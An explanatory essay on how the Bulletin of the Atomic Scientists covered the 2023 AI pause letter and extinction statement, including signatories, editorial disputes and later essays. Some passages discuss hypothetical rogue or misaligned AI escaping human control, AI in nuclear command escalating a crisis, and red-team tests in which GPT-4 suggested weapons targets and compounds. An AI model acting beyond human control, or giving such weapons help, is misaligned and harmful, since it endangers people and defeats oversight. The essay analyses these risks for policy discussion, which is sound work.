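# How the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists covered the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

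## The two 2023 warnings and the publication that reported them

In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made artificial intelligence a household subject, two American nonprofits published warnings about where the technology was heading. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on March 22, asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on May 30, ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The first soon became known as the pause letter, and the center called the second the extinction statement.

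The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists covered both warnings. Veterans of the American atomic bomb program founded it in Chicago in 1945, and most people know it for the Doomsday Clock, its yearly symbol of how close humanity is to destroying civilization. Its president, its reporters, its outside authors and the board that sets the Clock each treated the warnings differently.

### The pause letter

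The institute asked "all AI labs" to immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released the week before. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key company, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on March 31, explained that the call did not cover general research or products already on the market, and that it concerned a very small pool of developers.

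The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The FAQ suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, so that a pause could cover every run above some threshold. It did not specify the threshold, which anyone trying to verify a pause would have needed.

The letter presents the harms through four rhetorical questions about whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", build nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace them, and risk losing control of civilization. People were already worried about propaganda and lost jobs in 2023. The other two questions concern misalignment risk, the risk that a capable AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot be stopped. The supporting footnote is just as mixed. It cites the "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily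 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, a critique of large language models and their current harms, directly above Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Readers of those two works have often disagreed with each other.

During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Any system that followed the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". At the same time, developers would work with policymakers on AI regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks to separate real from synthetic material, auditing, legal liability, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption.

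That is a lot for half a year, and the institute conceded in its FAQ that it would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months." This is in tension with another answer on the same page, in which the institute replied to fears that rivals abroad would catch up by saying six months was too short for that. That answer works for a brief pause but gets weaker the longer the pause must run to achieve its purpose, and the letter asked for *at least* six months.

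Institute staff wrote the text in consultation with the heads of several nonprofits and a few AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Everyone else first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Besides Bengio and Russell, the best-known signatories were Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Rachel Bronson, then president of the Bulletin, is also on the list of signatories.

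Counts of the pause letter's signatures vary by date and source. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 prominent early signers. On March 31, Akhil (2023) reported over 30,000 signatures in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, but the institute's own copy of the letter from May 5 shows 27,565. Vetting probably explains the drop. The letter had leaked before its release, pranksters had added false names, and the institute then tightened its checks. A year later, Aguirre (2024) again reported more than 30,000 in *The Pause Letter*, and in 2026 the institute's page showed 31,810.

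### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's signed, 22-word statement declares that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", together with other dangers that threaten whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The organizers deliberately left demands out of the extinction statement. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that they had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list "dilutes the message". The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) added that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. According to a short preamble, the statement is meant to open up discussion and create "common knowledge". The idea is that experts who worry in private learn from the list of signatories how many colleagues worry too, and those colleagues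 learn the same about them.

Over 300 people had signed the statement by the day of its release, according to *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023). They included Bengio again, Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three executives had signed the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta were missing and that the center had confirmed each signature by email or in person. This check prevented the false names that had appeared on the pause letter. Some signatories came from the Bulletin's own fields, including Angela Kane, a former United Nations high representative for disarmament, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University.

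### Accepting one without the other

Signatories of the extinction statement agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside nuclear war. That view alone does not justify the pause letter's demand that particular companies stop a particular activity now. Supporting the demand also requires believing that the danger lies in training ever larger models, that labs or governments could actually bring about a halt, and that they would use the time well. Someone who rejects any of these premises can still consider extinction from AI a global priority. Conversely, worries about propaganda and unemployment alone are a reason to want a pause, but not to rank AI with nuclear war.

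Hinton is the clearest example of someone who backed one warning but not the other. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, and he left Google that spring to talk more openly about the risks. In early May he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". He also placed himself "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and thought it was close enough that people should work hard and put a lot of resources into it right away, Fortune reported. Three weeks later he signed the extinction statement.

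He objected that stopping was not feasible. MIT Sloan reported his view that stopping AI development might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, partly because companies and countries compete. He told CNN that "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't." He wanted development to continue for its benefits, with comparable resources going into safety. But in the same CNN interview, which KTVZ carried, he said it was not clear to him that the problem could be solved at all.

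Hinton described the letter as a petition to "stop working on AI", which is much broader than what it proposed. His remark about China does not quite address the demand, because the institute wanted every key company to take part. He was predicting that this condition would not be met, and he was right at least in that no such pause followed.

### Why early signatories signed

Many early signatories supported the letter without believing in the catastrophe. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories about their views for *Why They're Worried*, a course paper they wrote that spring. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 through in-person conversations and the rest through one of two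 online forms.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory really expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the prominent names gave the letter a chance of public impact. Moshe Vardi of Rice University also signed, though he "disagreed with almost every line".

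They did share a conviction that AI development was moving too fast and a wish to say so in public. Some wanted to reach developers. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators and expected a thousand signatures to change nothing unless regulators acted. Others wanted to reach the general public.

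Most of them talked about misinformation, people's attachment to chatbots, fraud, lost jobs, the poor treatment of workers who label training data, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter raise. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi told the students. He declined to say whether it was coming and wanted to deal with present dangers. A minority did see an existential risk, including James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it carried even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

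About a quarter of the people the students wrote to responded, MIT was overrepresented by design, and the sample included nobody who had refused to sign. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge the small numbers and the sampling bias. Their paper therefore can't be used to estimate what share of the some 30,000 signatories feared extinction, but it does show that informed people signed the letter while doubting its central demand, its reasons, or both. The institute had already acknowledged in its FAQ that not all signatories agreed with the letter completely. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signatory, whether an officer of the Bulletin or anyone else, believed any particular sentence.

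### The Bulletin and its Clock

Both campaigns drew on the history that produced the Bulletin. In the newsletter announcing the pause letter, Akhil also recounted the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, two appeals from 1945 in which scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the atomic bomb, argued against using it on Japanese cities. Akhil then asked how likely AI labs were to stop, given commercial and geopolitical pressure. The press release for the extinction statement quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

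Neither appeal of 1945 succeeded. After the bombing of Hiroshima, Leo Szilárd and other project scientists met to discuss how to inform the public about science and its consequences, and by September they had formed the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago (University of Chicago, *The Doomsday Clock, explained*). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) dates its start to December 10, 1945. It began as a mimeographed newsletter, grew into a magazine and now publishes mainly online. It is an independent nonprofit.

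The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *About us* page lists its three main subjects as nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, which include AI. The website has a separate section for biosecurity. In 2020 the editor in chief, John Mecklin, told the Columbia Journalism Review that about 40 percent of the Bulletin's attention went to nuclear matters and another 40 percent to climate. He regarded disruptive technologies as a sort of "threat multiplier" of the other two, meaning something that makes other dangers more likely or harder to manage, whether or not it could cause a catastrophe alone. The extinction statement, by contrast, treats AI as a possible cause of extinction in its own right.

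"The Bulletin" can refer to its chief executive, its newsroom or its outside contributors. The president and chief executive, Bronson in 2023 and Alexandra Bell by 2025, runs the organization, including its publishing programs and the Clock. The newsroom, which Mecklin led in 2023, commissions and writes the coverage. Sara Goudarzi, who reported on the extinction statement, was its disruptive technologies editor by the start of 2026, according to the newsletter of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Outside scientists, officials and academics write many of the essays, and they speak for themselves. Mecklin told CJR that staff and contributors had always offered a variety of views, "some conflicting", on every subject.

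A 2008 vote split the original board of directors into the Governing Board and the Science and Security Board. The latter sets the hands of the Clock, advises the staff and serves as the publication's editorial advisory board, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* page from Bronson's presidency. The same page lists Bronson among the board's people, so the president, newsroom and board are distinct but not fully separate. The others listed are mostly specialists in nuclear policy, climate science and biosecurity. Herb Lin of Stanford works on cyber policy and the retired Air Force general Robert Latiff has written on technology and war, but no one's entry lists AI research as a field.

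The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the Doomsday Clock in 1947 for a magazine cover and set the hands at seven minutes to midnight, partly because it looked good to her. The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided alone whether to move them until his death in 1973. Today a board of 18 sets the time based on its judgment of events and trends. It meets twice a year, consults colleagues and a Board of Sponsors that includes Nobel laureates, and announces the time in late January. The Clock measured nuclear danger for its first six decades, and the Bulletin began considering climate change only in 2007.

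On January 24, 2023, the board moved the hands from 100 seconds to 90 seconds before midnight, the closest they had ever been. The press release, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023), attributed the change "largely but not exclusively" to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the greater risk of nuclear escalation. Its section on disinformation and disruptive technology covered election denial, Russian control of information, Chinese surveillance and threats against satellites, but did not mention AI. The announcement preceded the pause letter by eight weeks and the extinction statement by four months.

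## The president's signature, the news report and the editor's defence

Rachel Bronson, the Bulletin's president, was among the few signatories whom reporters named when the pause letter reached the press on March 29, 2023. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) included her in a short list with Steve Wozniak and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, and described the Bulletin as "a science-oriented advocacy group". Cade Metz and Gregory Schmidt of the New York Times named only four of the more than 1,000 signatories in a passage quoted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. Bronson was the fourth, identified as president of the organization that "sets the Doomsday Clock".

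The Science and Security Board sets the Clock, and it had not mentioned AI in its latest statement, then two months old. A reader could easily have taken Bronson's signature as the board's endorsement of the letter. The institute printed her title beside her name, as it did for the other prominent signatories, but a title on a petition normally just identifies the person. Bronson was not a specialist in AI, and her signature was news because of the Bulletin's nuclear history. She ran the Bulletin from 2015 to 2025 and writes on the Middle East, energy and the advancement of science and technology, according to her Salon author page, *Rachel Bronson*.

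No one else among the roughly 110 prominent signatories on the Future of Life Institute's list is shown with a Bulletin affiliation. But Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky, who signed the letter and hold senior posts at the institute, have written together for the Bulletin on AI and nuclear risk.

In May, Bronson wrote an opinion piece for Newsweek with Will Johnson, chief executive of the polling company Harris Poll. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) summarized their argument in its May 15 newsletter, saying that everyone has a role in demanding governance of AI, as at the dawn of the nuclear age. This parallel is about who should act, so it would hold even if AI were far less destructive than the bomb. Demanding governance is also a milder request than the pause letter Bronson had signed in March, since a government can license or audit AI systems without stopping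 anyone from training them.

Newsweek's headline, "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century", was much stronger. The Bulletin's newsletter phrased the same idea as a question. Editors usually write the headlines, so this one is poor evidence that Bronson equated the two technologies. In June she told the New York Times that the nuclear field offered many lessons and that "you don't have to equate them to learn from them". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) made this remark its quote of the day.

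### The pause letter in the Bulletin

The Bulletin itself described the letter on March 30, at the start of an article mainly about weapons. In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, Gaulkin (2023) described how OpenAI had invited specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks to test GPT-4 before its release. Near the end, he disclosed in brackets that Bronson had signed the letter. No separate Bulletin article about the letter has turned up from March or April 2023.

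Gaulkin suggested that the call for a halt might not be entirely at odds with OpenAI's position, because Sam Altman had admitted to being "a little bit scared" of the technology and had called for more regulation. The institute had made a similar connection in the letter, where it quoted an OpenAI statement that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and replied that the point had come. So the two sides disagreed mostly about timing, which is a significant difference because a company can support a future limit for years without slowing down.

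OpenAI had published the test results in a system card, a document on the model's risks released with GPT-4. The testers found that GPT-4 could suggest vulnerable public targets, re-engineer some biochemical compounds and provide useful information about companies that might help someone build a weapon, including companies more likely to violate US export restrictions. They saw the time it saved as a key danger, because the model could gather obscure public information and explain it to a non-expert. OpenAI said it had reduced such answers in the public version but that "many risks still remain".

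The experts Gaulkin interviewed were calmer than this list might suggest. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, one of OpenAI's testers, spent about ten hours with the model, mostly with a version that lacked the safety features, and "didn't think it was that scary". Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks pointed out that the model did not seem to provide the scientific steps between acquiring materials and developing and distributing a weapon. John Burden, who studies the evaluation of AI systems at Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone seeking such weapons. But Burden had signed the pause letter, and he worried that if the unrestricted model became public, people with enough resources could train it further on chemistry or on a particular target's schedule.

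Most of these dangers come from people misusing a model that already existed. A pause in training larger models would not have withdrawn GPT-4, prevented a leak, or stopped other developers from releasing similarly powerful models with weaker safeguards. The last of these was the bigger concern for Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. A pause would have given people more time to prepare in case the technology changed significantly, as Kahn said it might. Gaulkin's interviews therefore support the institute's call for shared protocols and outside audits more than its call to stop at GPT-4. They contain little about misalignment risk beyond Kahn's reassurance that "We're not at Terminator."

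The Bulletin's April 3 newsletter promoted the article by describing the weapons tests and did not mention the letter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). Ten days later, the Bulletin featured two more pieces on AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). In one, Sara Goudarzi discussed how news organizations should respond to chatbots. In the other, Robert Oppenheimer's grandson recommended scientific collaboration and less secrecy to avoid an AI arms race.

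### Goudarzi's report on the extinction statement

Goudarzi's (2023) short report on the extinction statement appeared the day the statement was released. She began by calling the signatories "industry professionals", then named Altman, Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton and mentioned more than 350 other researchers, executives and professionals. She also reminded readers of the pause letter.

Goudarzi divided the worries about AI into two groups. The "obvious effects" included misinformation, bias, copyright problems, plagiarism and influence on politics. The rest were "more hypothetical, science fictionish possibilities", such as systems that develop humanlike capabilities and use them for malign ends. Some risks do not suit this division. The weapons risks that Gaulkin had covered two months earlier fit neither group well, because they require a malicious person but not a humanlike machine.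 Misalignment is also a poor fit, because it does not require malice.

Goudarzi wrote that the people creating the technology often raise the second kind of worry, and asked why they still release it and keep improving it. She argued that humans have more control over AI than over a tsunami. If people really fear for humanity's survival, she suggested, "maybe it's time to put the brakes on." She also suggested that the loudest voices might not be giving the clearest account of what the technology could currently do.

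She then quoted a tweet by Emily Bender, the University of Washington linguist whose "stochastic parrots" paper the institute had cited in the pause letter. Bender accused "AI bros" of screaming about a monster to distract everyone from their own data theft, wasteful energy use, scaling up of biases and pollution of the information ecosystem. Goudarzi ended by writing that large language models predict text from patterns, not from understanding or knowledge, so they often make errors, and that they "aren't very good at innovating".

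The suspicion about motives is most plausible for the executives. CJR summarized a broader version of it, in which industry leaders hype the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible while pushing a harmful technology further and faster. Altman and Hassabis signed the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing, but not the pause letter, which asked their companies to pause some of their work.

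It is much less plausible for most of the others. Well over half of the pause letter's prominent signatories worked at universities or had retired from them, and few of these had an AI product to promote. Some had helped create the technology only in the sense that John Hopfield of Princeton had, by inventing an early kind of neural network. Three research scientists at DeepMind signed, although the letter asked all AI labs, including their own, to pause. Some signatories did have commercial interests, including Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI competed with OpenAI in image generation. The Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann told GBH that it was "deeply hypocritical" of Elon Musk to sign when Tesla had fought accountability for its self-driving software. Grimmelmann still thought a pause was a good idea, and the two views are consistent because Musk's conduct has no bearing on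 whether larger models are dangerous.

Bender's objection could hold even if the warnings about extinction were sincere, because they could still draw officials' attention away from biased systems and stolen data. To establish this, someone would have to show that regulators neglected present harms because of the warnings, and neither Bender's tweet nor Goudarzi's report contains an example. The objection is also stronger against the extinction statement, which mentions no present harm, than against the pause letter, in which the institute asked for audits, watermarks and legal liability as well as a pause.

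Goudarzi was right to ask why companies release what they fear, and she suggested that either they should stop or they are exaggerating. A third possibility is that they are frightened but believe that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a competitor. The institute had described this situation in the pause letter as an "out-of-control race", and for that reason demanded that every key company take part. A developer may also consider today's model safe enough to release while fearing a later one. OpenAI's months of testing before releasing GPT-4 are at least consistent with that. These explanations do not excuse the companies, but they mean that continuing to build AI does not prove that their leaders are insincere.

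The claim about weak abilities has held up poorly. By 2026 language models were producing original results in mathematics, so learning to predict text evidently did not keep them from innovating. Even in 2023, a list of GPT-4's mistakes could not refute the two warnings, because both were about where AI was heading and the institute wanted to stop only systems *more* powerful than GPT-4. Some signatories also had a low opinion of the existing models. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, signed the pause letter because he feared "mediocre AI" in wide use, including by criminals and terrorists, and he disagreed with those who expected machines to improve themselves beyond human control any time soon. Goudarzi's advice not to believe a falsehood because it sounds authoritative was consistent with his view. The later progress removes one reason for dismissing the extinction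 statement, though a system would need more than ability to be dangerous on that scale.

Goudarzi distrusted the people giving the warnings, but her remark about the brakes comes close to what Bronson had signed. She may have meant it as a challenge, since people who truly feared extinction would stop. Taken literally, it is an argument for a pause. Her comparison with the tsunami supports that argument, because a pause makes sense only if people can control the technology. She did not address how to get all the competitors to pause together, the problem that had led Hinton to call a pause unrealistic.

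She was still writing about the companies' power more than two years later. In its January 1, 2026, newsletter, the Bulletin introduced her selection of the past year's articles, which covered the AI revolution and Big Tech's growing influence over government and the rest of society.

### Mecklin's answers

A week after the report appeared, Mike Laws of CJR asked John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor in chief, about it by email. Laws thought Goudarzi had sounded somewhat skeptical. Mecklin replied that she had "simply said the statement had been issued" and mentioned that people had differing views of AI's dangers. He thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the potential downsides seriously and begin "crafting management regimes" for the broad range of AI technologies. Such regimes are close to the governance Bronson and Johnson had called for in Newsweek, and they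 do not require a pause or a belief that extinction is likely.

Laws then pointed out that Goudarzi had criticized people for sounding the alarm about a technology they had built, even though veterans of the Manhattan Project had founded the Bulletin. Mecklin replied that he did not see the inconsistency. Her article, he said, "merely noted" that AI was already causing significant problems, and that some observers wondered whether warnings about future threats were meant to distract from efforts to regulate existing ones.

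That is a generous description of the article. The only observer Goudarzi quoted was Bender, who asserted that there was a distraction rather than wondering whether there was one. Goudarzi also argued her own view in the brief news item. She used the word "science fictionish", asked why the makers kept going, suggested that the loudest voices might not be the clearest and judged the models poor at innovating. She quoted no signatory in reply.

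Mecklin also left the comparison with the Manhattan Project largely unanswered, although there was a good answer. The Bulletin's founders had built a weapon and then informed the public of the consequences, while Altman and Hassabis were warning about AI as their companies went on developing it. Having built something does not discredit a person's warning about it, and may well make the warning better informed, but it is fair to question a warning from people who are still building. Hinton, who had left Google, looks more like the founders than like the executives Goudarzi named alongside him.

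Mecklin cited Bronson's Newsweek article to show that the Bulletin's staff and contributors held different views. It is a good example of an officer and a reporter disagreeing, although it ran in another publication. Another example came within days, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) introduced an essay on regulating AI in its June 12 newsletter with the premise that nuclear weapons and AI "both have the potential to destroy the world". Two weeks earlier, Goudarzi had treated that kind of possibility as close to science fiction.

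In 2022 Mecklin told Covering Climate Now, a climate-journalism initiative, that the Bulletin covered the most important things first, because without attention to existential problems "there won't be a civilization" in which the other issues could play out. Applied to AI, this rule would put extinction ahead of the harms on Bender's list, the ordering she objected to. But an editor can apply it only if he already knows which problems are existential, and in 2023 the experts disagreed about whether AI was one.

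Laws also asked whether AI could affect the Clock's setting by itself or only through its connection with nuclear weapons. Mecklin said the Science and Security Board discussed how the threats overlap, including automation in weapons and their command systems. He said scientists and policy experts differed significantly over whether artificial general intelligence would ever arrive, and how soon. Board members had discussed those differences, he said, but he did not say what they had concluded. He used "artificial general intelligence" to mean a machine superintelligence that might threaten humanity, whereas many researchers use it for AI that matches people across most tasks.

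## Interviews and essays for and against the warnings

Four months after Mecklin told CJR that experts disagreed about superintelligence, the Bulletin published an interview with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who had signed both warnings. In *'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio*, he and the science writer Susan D'Agostino discussed attention-grabbing headlines, taboos among AI researchers and why top researchers disagree about the danger, according to the Bulletin's October 19 newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). The Bulletin had already published an essay by three leaders of the Future of Life Institute that July. In 2024 it ran two essays by critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons.

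### Bengio's case for buying time

In April 2023, Bengio said that AI could become "as destructive as nuclear bombs" in as little as two years if training went on unabated and unregulated (Patriquin, 2023, *A father of AI looks on from Montreal, sick with worry*). No AI system had done damage on that scale by April 2025, but Bengio had warned about what AI could become and had not predicted an attack. In an October 2025 interview, he warned that machines far more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's existence within a decade, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*.

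Bengio told D'Agostino that AI might develop faster than governments could regulate it, and that a few companies could gain economic dominance and possibly political control, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization*. He said regulation can make catastrophes less likely "or, equivalently, push back the time" at which one happens, and can also limit the damage.

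The word "equivalently" is accurate if the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year. At 2 percent a year, the average wait is 50 years, and a rule that halves the yearly chance doubles the wait to 100. A six-month pause by itself delays a catastrophe by half a year at most, and the yearly chance then returns to what it was, unless people have used the time to make later systems safer. Bengio's argument therefore supports lasting regulation better than it supports the pause he had signed for. By this reasoning, the shared protocols and audits in the pause letter matter more than the pause itself.

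Bengio meant his "humanity defense organization" for the case where regulation fails. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he suggested a group of nonprofit, nongovernmental labs in several countries that would work together to defend democracy and human rights, and to protect people from AI systems acting on their own. He thought the stakes justified such a "plan B" even if a catastrophe was unlikely.

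This plan is hard to combine with a long pause, because labs that defend people against a rogue AI would probably need very capable AI themselves, which someone would have to keep building. Nonprofit labs would not face commercial pressure to hurry, but they would still have to keep their own systems under control. Bengio has since worked on that problem, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million to build "non-agentic" AI, meaning systems that do not pursue goals of their own. According to the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the model would form hypotheses to explain its data and assign them probabilities. Its training texts would be labeled as "communication acts", so that the model learns that somebody made a claim without learning that the claim is true.

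To find out where experts disagree, Bengio also gave readers of *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* four statements about events that could together lead to a catastrophe with a rogue AI, and invited them to estimate how likely each one was. The first is that within ten years, without relevant changes in regulation, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost a midsize company could afford.

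Small disagreements about each step produce large disagreements about the result because the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of four steps a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets about 13 percent for the whole sequence. At 90 percent a step the result is about 66 percent, and at 30 percent it is below 1 percent. Experts' published estimates vary at least as much. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed estimates of 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome from Dario Amodei and 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It also included the view of Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton had given 10 to 20 percent while saying that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

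Breaking the question into steps still involves guesswork. But it can let two people see that they agree about how fast AI will improve and disagree about whether anyone could control it, which they couldn't learn from a list of signatures.

### Three leaders of the institute on nuclear command

Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark wrote *Artificial Escalation* (2023) for the Bulletin to accompany a film of the same name, which the Future of Life Institute released on July 17, 2023. In the film, set in 2032, the United States and China have built AI into their nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that detect an attack and carry orders to the forces. They hoped for better intelligence and more time to decide, but events run out of control.

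The three authors had all signed the pause letter but do not mention it. Their argument does not depend on the size of a model, because a military could cause the accident they describe with software much weaker than GPT-4. A halt in training would not stop it from connecting existing software to its missile warning system. They ask governments for "hard limits" on AI in nuclear command, and for more trust and transparency. This request is narrower than a pause and in some ways more practical, since only a few governments have nuclear weapons.

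They worry first about what happens when two such systems face each other, because each side can test its own system carefully and still not know how it will react to the other's. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when competing trading programs wiped trillions of dollars off the stock market in under an hour. If anything, the comparison is too mild, because share prices recovered most of their losses the same day and nobody can call back a missile. No two nuclear-armed powers have fought a nuclear war, so developers would have to train the systems on simulations, with incomplete knowledge of the adversary's forces. And in a network that joins all the sensors, a hacked or faulty part can feed false information to the rest.

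Aguirre and two colleagues think the usual answer, keeping a human in charge of the final decision, is not enough. An officer with minutes to decide and no reliable line to the other side will probably accept the recommendation of a machine that even its designers do not understand. People would then have given up control "under the illusion that they still have it". Aguirre and colleagues call this the most realistic way of losing control, ahead of a rogue AI or malicious use.

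That ranking is striking because it comes from leaders of the institute that had asked, four months earlier, whether people should build nonhuman minds that might replace them. In the essay, the deaths come from nuclear weapons and AI makes their use more likely, much as in Mecklin's idea of a threat multiplier. Like the pause letter, the essay describes a race in which speed takes priority over safety, and its authors warn that an arms race can become "a suicide race".

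In 2026, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argued that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon, but is making people more likely to start one. People also take part in every decision in the film, at least nominally, so the disagreement is smaller than the title suggests.

### Nuclear war or nuclear winter

In February 2024, security experts Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack challenged the extinction statement directly in the Bulletin's *Today's AI Threat*. They objected to comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, calling this a misleadingly simple analogy from the early Cold War that leaves out what people later learned about nuclear danger. In a passage that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) included in its newsletter, they wrote that the analogy could also do harm by encouraging "the same kind of all-or-nothing thinking"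 that drove some of the worst dynamics of the arms race. They proposed nuclear winter as a better comparison.

The blast and heat of a nuclear weapon do their damage at once and mostly near the target, but a nuclear winter would starve people in countries that no missile had hit. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, causing harvests to fail. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why a nuclear weapons ban would threaten, not save, humanity* (2024) cites a 2022 study estimating that nuclear winter could kill over five billion people after a war between the United States and Russia.

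Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe a similar spread of damage from AI, in which disinformation makes people distrustful, social media algorithms polarize them, and mass-produced fake media weaken democratic debate and people's sense of a shared reality. Like Goudarzi, they put these present harms ahead of what they call the "machine overlords", but unlike her they connect the harms to a possible global disaster.

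The difference matters for policy because prevention is the only defense against a single blow, while a chain of failures gives people several chances to step in. After a nuclear war, food reserves and continued trade could save many lives even with soot in the sky. For AI, the equivalent would be trustworthy sources of information and institutions that can withstand large amounts of fake content. A pause in training larger models would provide neither.

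But nuclear winter is an odd choice for anyone who wants to play down extinction, because it is the part of nuclear war that could kill the most people. Much of the case for treating nuclear war as a threat to all humanity depends on it. Zimmer's own research treats nuclear winter as an existential risk. According to the profile *Dan Zimmer*, his doctoral dissertation covered how public concern about ecological existential risks, including nuclear winter, changed political debate from the 1980s on. The argument therefore disputes one account of how extinction would happen, without disputing the risk itself.

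The extinction statement also probably doesn't describe a sudden machine takeover. The signatories compared AI with "pandemics and nuclear war". A pandemic spreads over months, and "nuclear war" includes the nuclear winter as well as the explosions. The Center for AI Safety gave no account of how AI might kill people. Some public commentators did imagine a sudden takeover, and the criticism fits them better.

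The new analogy also has problems. Nuclear winter has a clear trigger, the burning of cities, but nobody could say when disinformation started to erode democracy. Climate change seems closer because it has many sources and does its damage gradually. The nuclear winter analogy also needs a plausible route from polarization to mass starvation. One possible route is indirect. In a comment on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons lies in how a war would contribute to other dangers, for example by disrupting international cooperation. Weakened democracies could similarly make AI harder to control.

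The science of nuclear winter is unsettled. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a study of nuclear war's environmental effects in June 2025, and *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) described scientists as divided. In May 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) noted that researchers were studying limited wars with smaller arsenals, which might not cause an irreversible winter. This uncertainty fits the argument of Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack, who chose the comparison partly because the cascades are uncertain, but it also means that the comparison cannot be used to predict how bad AI will be.

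Their fear that apocalyptic language distorts policy has some support in later research. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people talk about military AI and nuclear weapons, found that such language shapes regulation and that regulators increasingly favor risk management and nonproliferation over disarmament or preventive bans. If the same holds for civilian AI, talk of extinction could lead governments to manage existing systems instead of halting development.

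### How far AI resembles the bomb

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, September 2024) questions the nuclear analogy as a guide to governing AI. It begins with the extinction statement, then turns to proposals for institutions modeled on nuclear ones. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had suggested an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs, and Sam Altman had suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The extinction statement proposes neither. Klyman and Piliero also accept that AI poses catastrophic risks, so someone could agree with their whole essay and still sign the statement. Their advice is harder to reconcile with the pause letter, because they tell policymakers not to try to "lock down AI development".

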